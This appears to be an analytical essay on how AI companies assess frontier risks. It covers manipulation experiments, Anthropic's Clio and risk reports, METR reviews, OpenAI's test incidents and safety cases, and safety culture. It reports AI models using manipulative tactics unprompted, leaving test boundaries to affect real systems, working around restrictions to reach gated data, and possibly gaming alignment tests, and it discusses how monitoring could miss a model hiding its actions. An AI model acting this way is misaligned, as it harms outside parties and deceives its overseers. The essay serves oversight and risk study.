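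Google DeepMind's researchers define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion instead offers evidence that the person can examine. On this definition, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, and the researchers call this wrong process harm. Outcome harm occurs if the manipulation also leads people to change their beliefs or behaviour against their own interests.

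Each participant considered one of three subjects:

- **Public policy:** whether to support a measure such as police use of live facial recognition.
- **Finance:** how to divide an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one.
- **Health:** which of two food supplements to prefer, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

Participants gave their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group read six cards that favoured one option. The second talked to the model, which was secretly instructed to promote one option but not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The third talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics. Each conversation had at least five exchanges.

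Afterwards participants gave their view again and chose whether to act on it. They could sign a petition, ask to consult an adviser, or put some of their payment towards a donation, an investment or a trial supply of the supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

### Changes in belief and behaviour

The researchers counted a participant's view as stronger if it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale it already leaned towards, for instance from 40 to 20. They counted participants as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. The first measure covers participants who started at exactly 50 or on the side that the cards or the model encouraged, and the second covers those who started on the opposite side. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

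| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI with a secret goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: stronger view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: stronger view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: stronger view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which can sound larger than the change in percentages. The odds of stronger views on finance were 99 to 489 with cards and 316 to 328 with the AI told to manipulate. That is an odds ratio of 4.76, although the share of people with stronger views roughly tripled, from 17% to 49%.

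Participants' behaviour changed less than their beliefs. The share who signed a petition rose from 34% with cards to 39% and 40% with the two versions of the AI. The share who risked their bonus on an investment rose from 52% to 60% and 62%. The AI had no statistically significant effect on donations, requests for advice about money or health, or supplement purchases.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, reports that the AI was least effective on health. This is true relative to the cards, but the AI told to manipulate strengthened 59% of views on health and only 49% on finance. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by ordinary people, while the finance cards resembled analysts' opinions. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, which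 the researchers suggest may be due to its built-in safeguards. The result is therefore weak evidence that people are harder to manipulate about their health.

Results in India differed from those in Britain and America in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to act on their views about policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened those views. The researchers pooled the card and AI groups for these comparisons, so the differences may show how people in each country respond to such tasks in general rather than how easily an AI can influence them.

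### How often the model manipulates and how well it works

The researchers had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model with only a secret goal. Like the shop's assistant, the second model sometimes used manipulative tactics without being told to.

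The version told to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but the two were about equally successful at changing views on policy, and the difference was not significant. Across all three subjects, the version told to manipulate did significantly better on three of twelve measures.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position when they encountered appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when they encountered attacks on another group or attempts to make them doubt sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting. The counts of these tactics are also uncertain. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human reviewers only 57% of the time on a set with many borderline cases.

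The experiments therefore do not show how much of the change in belief was due to manipulation. Unlike a card, the AI could answer people's questions, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure of success may include ordinary persuasion. A fourth group, talking to an AI that openly and honestly argued for one option, would help separate this from manipulation. Without that group, a company cannot tell whether filtering out every manipulative tactic would change users' decisions much.

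### Using the results to set a threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its frontier safety framework in September 2025. The level requires both a substantial effect on beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and severe harm as a result. According to King, Google bases its tests for this risk on the experiments, including its tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

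The experiments are relevant to the first condition because they show that the model can change beliefs, and sometimes small financial choices, in settings like those Google has in mind. But Google describes the level as exploratory and gives no figure for a "substantial" change, so outsiders cannot tell whether an odds ratio of 4.76 is close to the limit. Akbulut and colleagues do not report that Google changed the model or delayed its release because of the results.

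The second condition depends on facts outside the laboratory, such as how many people the manipulation reaches. Suppose it persuades an extra 10% of them to make a bad investment, roughly the increase seen in the finance experiment, and each loses $20,000. If a gang of fraudsters reaches 10,000 people, the loss is $20 million. If somebody secretly changes the instructions of an assistant with 100 million users, the same model ability causes a loss of $200 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. These figures are probably too high, because people would take more care with $20,000 than with the bonus of about $1 that the participants risked.

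Google's threshold could also miss a change in how often a model manipulates, as with GPT-4o's flattery. If a later model used manipulative tactics without being told to in 25% of replies, instead of 8.8%, many more users would encounter them, even if the model's maximum persuasiveness had not increased.

### What a short experiment leaves out

An experiment with a single conversation cannot show what happens to people who talk to the same assistant for months. Suppose each conversation moves a person's view by 5 points, and half of any shift fades within a month. Someone who has one such conversation a month will eventually be about 10 points from their original view after each one, and someone who has one a week will be about 31 points away. The experiment would measure a shift of 5 points in both cases. Real shifts may not accumulate this way. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 1980 study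 in which repetition made a message more persuasive only up to a point.

An effect too small to detect among individual users can still matter to a society, which Weidinger and colleagues give as a reason to study whole systems. For example, the share of people who donated rose from 12% with cards to 15% with AI, but with about 1,200 people in each group, the difference could have been due to chance. If the difference is real, an AI that spoke to 10 million people would produce roughly 260,000 extra donors.

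Institutions may respond as well. Journalists could expose a campaign, banks could delay suspicious payments, and rival campaigns could use AI to argue the other side. Google relies on such responses when it decides how strongly to protect a manipulative model against theft. It argues that costly security is less necessary because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. This may be right, but these experiments cannot test it because it concerns the third layer. A societal impact assessment could test it, for instance by measuring how quickly past campaigns were exposed and whether people later returned to their earlier views.

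Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly address the manipulation of groups and societies. They also studied neither the use of AI to write propaganda nor conversations about mental health, companionship and romance, where people who rely emotionally on a chatbot might be easier to influence.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from Google in April 2025, when it dropped persuasion as a tracked category in its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The framework originally tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion by then.

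Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must meet five criteria. There must be a plausible path to harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and a severe outcome. The outcome must also be impossible at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, and its harm must be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not qualify, but did not specify which criteria it failed. It added that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, and said it supports state laws on labelling the origin of AI content.

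OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to address persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, rather than through a threshold. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, its label for risks that need more study before it can track them.

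OpenAI's argument is partly right, because better tests of a model would do little to help voters recognise a forged video made with somebody else's software. But a company may still be well placed to measure a problem that society has to solve, because only the company can see how its model behaves in millions of conversations. Google's experiments also weaken any claim that persuasion cannot be measured. The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because a gradual loss of trust is not immediate and may be reversible for years. That criterion would also exclude many other diffuse harms, however large they eventually became.

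### Whether the decision still stands

OpenAI has since listed manipulation as a risk again, but not in the Preparedness Framework, which sets its capability thresholds. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU, whose code of practice covers manipulation. The document includes harmful manipulation among four systemic risks. For the other three, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It does neither for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. OpenAI (2026) also stated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

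Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still applied the April 2025 version. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the decision to leave persuasion out of the framework still stands.

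Monitoring suits the influence operations that OpenAI has in mind, in which people use its models to write propaganda and post it elsewhere. Investigators can find and close the accounts, but this does not tell them whether the propaganda changed anyone's mind. Google's experiments do not cover such operations. Monitoring is less suited to the shop's assistant, because customers may never suspect manipulation and so have no reason to report it.

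## Anthropic's use of deployment evidence in its risk reports

Deployment evidence is information about use, misuse and incidents that a company gathers after it releases a model or starts using it internally. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gathers several kinds. A system called Clio summarises large numbers of conversations, and investigators look into accounts that seem to be breaking the rules. Anthropic also studies what people want from AI in their work and private lives. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), for example, draws on answers from 81,000 users in 159 countries. Monitoring programs check what AI agents do when Anthropic's staff use them for coding and research.

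Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published risk reports, which assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The policy behind these reports specifies a role for some deployment evidence and leaves out the rest.

### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for staff to see how people use Claude without reading their conversations. Suppose a woman asks Claude to help her write to the council about a blocked drain in her village. Clio processes her conversation along with many thousands of others:

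1. **Extract facets.** Clio records certain attributes of each conversation. It counts some directly, such as the number of messages. An AI model writes others, such as "help with a complaint to a local authority", and leaves out the woman's name and village.
2. **Group similar conversations.** Clio turns each description into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into a set number of groups around central points.
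3. **Describe the groups.** A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. **Build a hierarchy.** Clio gathers thousands of small groups into a few dozen broad ones, so that "complaints to local authorities" might fall under "formal letters".
5. **Explore.** Staff browse the groups on a map or a tree. They can colour the map by another facet, for instance to see where Claude refuses most often.

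Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model omits private details when it describes a conversation and again when it summarises a group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

### How well the tests support it

Tamkin and colleagues created 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, in several languages, and asked Clio how many belonged to each broad category. It was 94% accurate, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so accuracy on real conversations may be lower. The test is also a poor measure of how well Clio detects rare dangers. If 10 conversations in a million concern a weapon, a system could misplace all 10 and lose only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy.

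To test privacy, the researchers ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. But they could not offer a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about one person. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's output. In principle, an attacker who knew a little about the woman in the village could use dozens of accounts to submit complaints similar to hers, so that Clio would place her conversation in a group large enough to keep.

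### What Clio has found, and what it can miss

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, staff switch off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised people can trace results to individual accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts used to produce spam, which Anthropic banned. Anthropic also used Clio to watch for unforeseen problems before the 2024 American elections and after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October that year.

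The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag or block harmful conversations. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They had also wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications and with the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. But the researchers relied on another Claude model to judge which conversations were concerning, so they would not have noticed a mistake that the model and the classifiers shared.

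Anthropic has banned accounts based on Clio's findings and can use it to improve its filters, but Clio's design makes it poorly suited to detecting catastrophic tail risk. It looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It cannot establish what users intend or what they do after closing the chat. It also excludes conversations that Anthropic does not retain under its agreements with some customers. The researchers also state that Clio can never prove that a behaviour is absent.

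### Ten dangerous conversations in a million

A detector that examines every conversation could in principle find a single case, but it would have to deal with a very low base rate, meaning that almost everything it examines is harmless. Suppose a million conversations include 10 truly dangerous ones. The detector catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
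- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000

Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is real, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of conversations correctly. OpenAI's counts of users with possible signs of psychosis have the same problem.

A second check can make the workload manageable. If a more careful model keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, staff have to read about 18 conversations, of which 8 are dangerous. But the two stages together miss about two of the original ten dangerous conversations, and one missed conversation may be enough to help someone make a biological weapon.

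Now suppose the detector finds nothing. If it catches 90% of dangerous conversations, its chance of missing all 10 is 1 in 10 billion, so the company can be confident that there were fewer than 10. But if users disguise their requests so well that it catches only 10%, its chance of missing all 10 is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The company couldn't tell from the lack of alerts alone which detection rate was right.

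A company can estimate its detector's catch rate by planting test conversations. If the detector finds 120 of 200, it catches about 60%, so nine real discoveries would suggest about 15 dangerous conversations in total. This works only if real attackers use the same kinds of disguise as the testers.

Anthropic encountered a version of this problem in 2026, when it searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found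 transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, which dated from January.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but it rests on only four cases. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four 1 time in 16. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so another kind of incident might have looked quite different in the records.

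### What enters a severe-risk judgement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its frontier safety framework. Version 3 took effect in February 2026 and introduced the risk reports. Anthropic had revised it four times by July. Every three to six months, a report must set out the threat models, the tests of each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the residual risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

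The policy requires test results but includes other evidence only "as appropriate". Different kinds of deployment evidence therefore have very different roles:

| Evidence | Role in the judgement |
|---|---|
| Clio's findings about ordinary use | No required role, though they could count as other evidence |
| Misuse investigations | Help Anthropic assess how easily attackers could get past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons |
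| Effects on work and society | Outside the policy |
| Records of AI agents at work inside Anthropic | Support the argument about misalignment |
| The pace of Anthropic's own progress | One of two ways to reach the threshold for automated research |

The capability threshold in the last row depends partly on what happens in the company. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also reaches the threshold if AI capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. Testing the model alone could not establish this second condition.

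Internal monitoring matters most in the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which argues from eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably could not do much harm unnoticed. Another, supported partly by experience with earlier Claude models, is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not discovered. A third is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appear only in certain situations. An appendix describes those safeguards, including automated monitoring of agents' work after the fact, tests of that monitoring, code review and restricted working environments.

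In this section, Anthropic gives less weight to customers' use of Claude because it judges that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe in that setting than inside the company. This fits the threat model, since helping to train its successor gives an agent a way to do damage that it wouldn't have when writing a customer's website.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, also lists deployment patterns and experience with earlier models as background to its other evidence. Past experience is reassuring only if new models resemble old ones, and the August report acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

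A risk report can also omit evidence because of timing. The August report covers the period to 15 July, and Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins on 30 July. Under the policy, a report may include later information but need not cover all of it. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and published these cases separately from its risk reports, though similar near misses could help it judge in the next report how well its safeguards work.

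Anthropic excludes social effects to keep the policy focused on catastrophes, and handles other concerns through its usage rules and its research on societal impacts. Google and Microsoft make the same division. But if a survey showed that people who rely on Claude were losing the ability to check its work, the finding would matter for loss of control as well as for education, and the policy does not assign anyone to bring it into the risk assessment.

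### Eleven months without the filters

The August report also disclosed a serious gap in Anthropic's protection against biological weapons. In May 2025 the company began releasing models with classifiers that block help with such weapons. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even a relatively unskilled attacker.

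A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the system neither recorded suspicious exchanges nor sent them to anyone for review. Staff could find them later only by going back to the original transcripts.

Anthropic did so, using Claude Sonnet 5 to read everything people had written on the platforms in that period. Claude marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, though the scan may have missed some cases. It's less reassuring about the safeguards, because an attacker could have used the gap for most of a year without setting off an alert.

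The threat model included the right actor and weapon, and Anthropic had built a safeguard for that path, but the threat model omitted a group of users who could bypass the safeguard. An engineer who mapped every way to access the AI model, as Leveson and Thomas recommend, would have had a good chance of finding the contractors' platforms and asking which controls applied there. A fault tree might have shown that one setting could disable both the block and the record of what got through. Clio's published analysis could not have revealed the gap because it covered ordinary users of Claude.ai.

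thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another lapse that the August report disclosed, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. Records of agents' work can support a claim about safety only for the agents that the monitoring covers.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August. METR examined the new estimate in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk had been low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

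They were much more critical of the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the company's internal version, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore have overestimated one of the safeguards its conclusion depended on.

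A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited abilities can become outdated, because the same monitoring may not be enough for a model that is better at hiding what it does. The "improbable" rating for Codex and weapons also became outdated.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. Anthropic's feedback led METR to make minor changes, but not to alter its conclusions. Anthropic does not seem to have published a separate reply.

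METR had more access for its next assessment, including to extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of any significantly redacted risk report on a model that crosses the threshold.

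METR had also reviewed the February report's section on automated research, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Both reviews depended on material that other outsiders could not see. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports for increasing transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

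Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that audits alone cannot solve this because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could verify. For example, it is hard to tell whether a model does well on an alignment test because it is safe or because it learned to pass it during training. Publishing more of the evidence would let other researchers dispute how to interpret it. Anthropic could publish summary figures such as catch rates and withhold details that would help an attacker, as Carlucci and colleagues suggest for coding agents.

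Cotra also says that, after a series of misalignment incidents, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Evidence from tests and internal use has therefore affected how Anthropic develops its models, while Clio's published effects have been on accounts and filters.

### Attempted use and reach in OpenAI's report

Clio cannot follow a conversation into the outside world, but investigators sometimes can. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence campaigns that used ChatGPT and assesses the impact of each. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, gives the main findings:

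| Campaign | What the operators used ChatGPT for | How far their work spread |
|---|---|---|
| Russian, in Latin America | Fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings | Some false claims prompted fact-checks and official denials |
| Iranian, about the conflict with the US: articles | Improving articles and pitching them to editors under seven false names | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers |
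| Iranian: comments | Batches of social media comments in English and Persian | Few likes, views or replies |

Counting attempts could have led to the wrong priorities. One person can generate hundreds of comments in an afternoon, but these attracted little attention. A single article in an established outlet might reach thousands of readers. Records of how many people each attempt reached could also help researchers test numerical models like SaferAI's.

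But a campaign's wide reach doesn't show that AI gave it much uplift. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, higher than any campaign it had previously disrupted. Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. People in Latin America, apparently unaware of who employed them, did much of the research that the campaign's front organisation published. The campaign might have spread almost as far without AI.

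An official denial proves that a false claim attracted attention, but readers may have believed the denial. The operators' reports are also weak evidence of success, because the operators had a reason to impress their superiors.

Anthropic could follow OpenAI's example for harms that leave public traces, such as spam, fraud and propaganda. This would be much harder for the threat models in its risk reports. Somebody building a biological weapon would hide the work, and the first visible sign might be an outbreak. An agent that sabotaged its successor's training might leave no public trace. For these dangers, a company has to judge the risk from the attempts it detects and the number it expects to miss.

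## OpenAI's 2026 test incident, its safety cases and its safety culture

A company has to test what a new model can do before releasing it, and the tests themselves can cause harm. In July 2026, models in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI left their intended boundaries and affected the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That month, an Anthropic model in one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests acted against a real software project, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), though the institute says no harm resulted.

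### A test has hazards of its own

Risk assessments mostly use capability tests as a source of evidence, but a test is also an operation in which people run a powerful model on real computers. The possible losses include damage to an outside company, theft of the tester's files and a false result. One hazard is that the model can act on systems outside the test, so the testers need safeguards against this, people watching for it and someone who can end the test.

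Capability thresholds offer little help here because the test result determines which safeguards a company needs. Nobody knows the result while the test is running, so the safeguards have to suit a model more capable than the testers expect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published two months before the incident, applied to the company's released models. It covered internal models only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight.

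Both tests ran with weakened safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that this allowed full testing of cyber risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) reports that the institute's test had cyber safeguards switched off. Weakening safeguards makes sense in such tests because testers can't measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try.

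That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a developer can monitor a model without restricting it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company already monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

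The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly before the incident. These were a hazard because models rarely gave up on such tasks, and some took greater risks the longer they tried. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising an impossible task and stopping.

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that many security experts thought basic cyber controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. If both are true, a better forecast of the models' abilities would have helped prevent the incidents only if staff had strengthened the controls in response.

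### Safety cases for training

The British nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI with four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

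On 28 September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. During alignment training, staff and AI agents look for faulty tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. For containment, OpenAI wants several layers of isolation, continual attempts to break them, and tamper-proof records of agents' work. Monitors have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and training pauses automatically if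 nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Once the safety case is complete, somebody from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of training are also accountable, in their performance reviews, for the safety case and for incidents.

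The dissent report could make the vetoes more useful. Suppose a safety case contains a serious flaw, and each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing it. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three rely on the same misleading summary from the training team, the chance may be little better than 30%. A critic from another team gives them a second account of the risk.

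The company also has to be ready to pause all affected training if a new problem undermines the safety case. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or scoring another model's answers. Otherwise a company could discard the model and still pass its faults on to other models. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

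### Safeguards from research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives a broader account and divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

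During research, OpenAI keeps frontier training off the internet and monitors everything the models do, because it does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. The controls are strict partly because OpenAI can run too many agents for people to read each action. It once set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

During internal use, the model is no longer isolated and can reach the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, partly by replaying records of real coding work. At release, OpenAI also has to deal with users who want to cause harm. Outside organisations test the most capable models, and investigators look for patterns of misuse across several accounts.

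Many of these safeguards combine a threat model with operational safety:

| Safeguard | What the threat model contributes | What operational safety contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated training | The possibility that a model will try to get out | Several barriers, so that one fault is not enough |
| Monitoring | The behaviour to look for | A deadline for staff and a pause if they miss it |
| Filters at release | Attackers who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Later checks for misuse that got through |
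| Safety case for training | A path to severe harm that the safeguards must block | A dissent report, vetoes and a plan to pause |
| Incident investigation | New kinds of misbehaviour for the next threat model | Root causes, notice to those affected and published lessons |

### Where the hazards come from

Feakins and colleagues published their critique in March, so it does not address OpenAI's guidelines, but it provides a way to assess them. They object that AI developers tend to argue a finished system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety.

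OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this objection because the safety case comes before the company continues a training run. But reinforcement learning normally follows pretraining, and by then the developer has already chosen the model's basic design and much of its data. Feakins and colleagues also warn against separate safety cases for separate stages. A training change that makes a model's reasoning harder to read, for example, would weaken monitoring at every later stage, even if each stage passed its own review.

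Safety engineers start from hazards, but OpenAI's guidelines are grouped under technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents, with no heading for hazards. They require monitoring for known types of misbehaviour. This should help prevent a repeat of past incidents, but it is less clear how staff would discover a previously unknown danger.

Continually trying to break the containment will reveal some new hazards, mostly technical ones. It would not reveal a hazard such as "a test continues after somebody has seen the model leave its boundaries", which depends on who hears the warning and whether they can stop the test. On the published evidence, OpenAI is more systematic about safeguards than about hazards, though it may keep a fuller list of hazards internally.

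Researchers also disagree about documents like the dissent report. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. That history is a good reason to check how well dissent reports work, but only a weak reason to abandon them. If everyone who writes a safety case wants the project to go ahead, giving a critic the duty to object is a sensible precaution against the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues themselves fear.

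They also question whether arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. A more capable system that nobody fully understands may need a safer organisation around it.

### Columbia and the parts of a safety culture

Safety culture means the shared habits and incentives that determine whether people in an organisation report dangers, listen to those reports and act on them. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason argued that it depends on people reporting problems, trusting that they will be treated fairly, and learning from what goes wrong. Somebody also needs the authority to stop work.

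The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how all of these can fail together. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. Sixteen days later the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

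Engineers had reported their concern during the flight and asked for pictures of the wing, but managers could not identify a formal requirement for the pictures and cancelled the request. Some engineers told investigators they had not pressed harder because they feared ridicule. NASA had also drawn the wrong lesson from earlier flights. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and after so many safe landings managers saw foam loss as a maintenance problem.

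The burden of proof may have mattered most. NASA's rules were supposed to require proof that a flight was safe, but these engineers found that they had to prove it was unsafe, and they couldn't do that without the pictures. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

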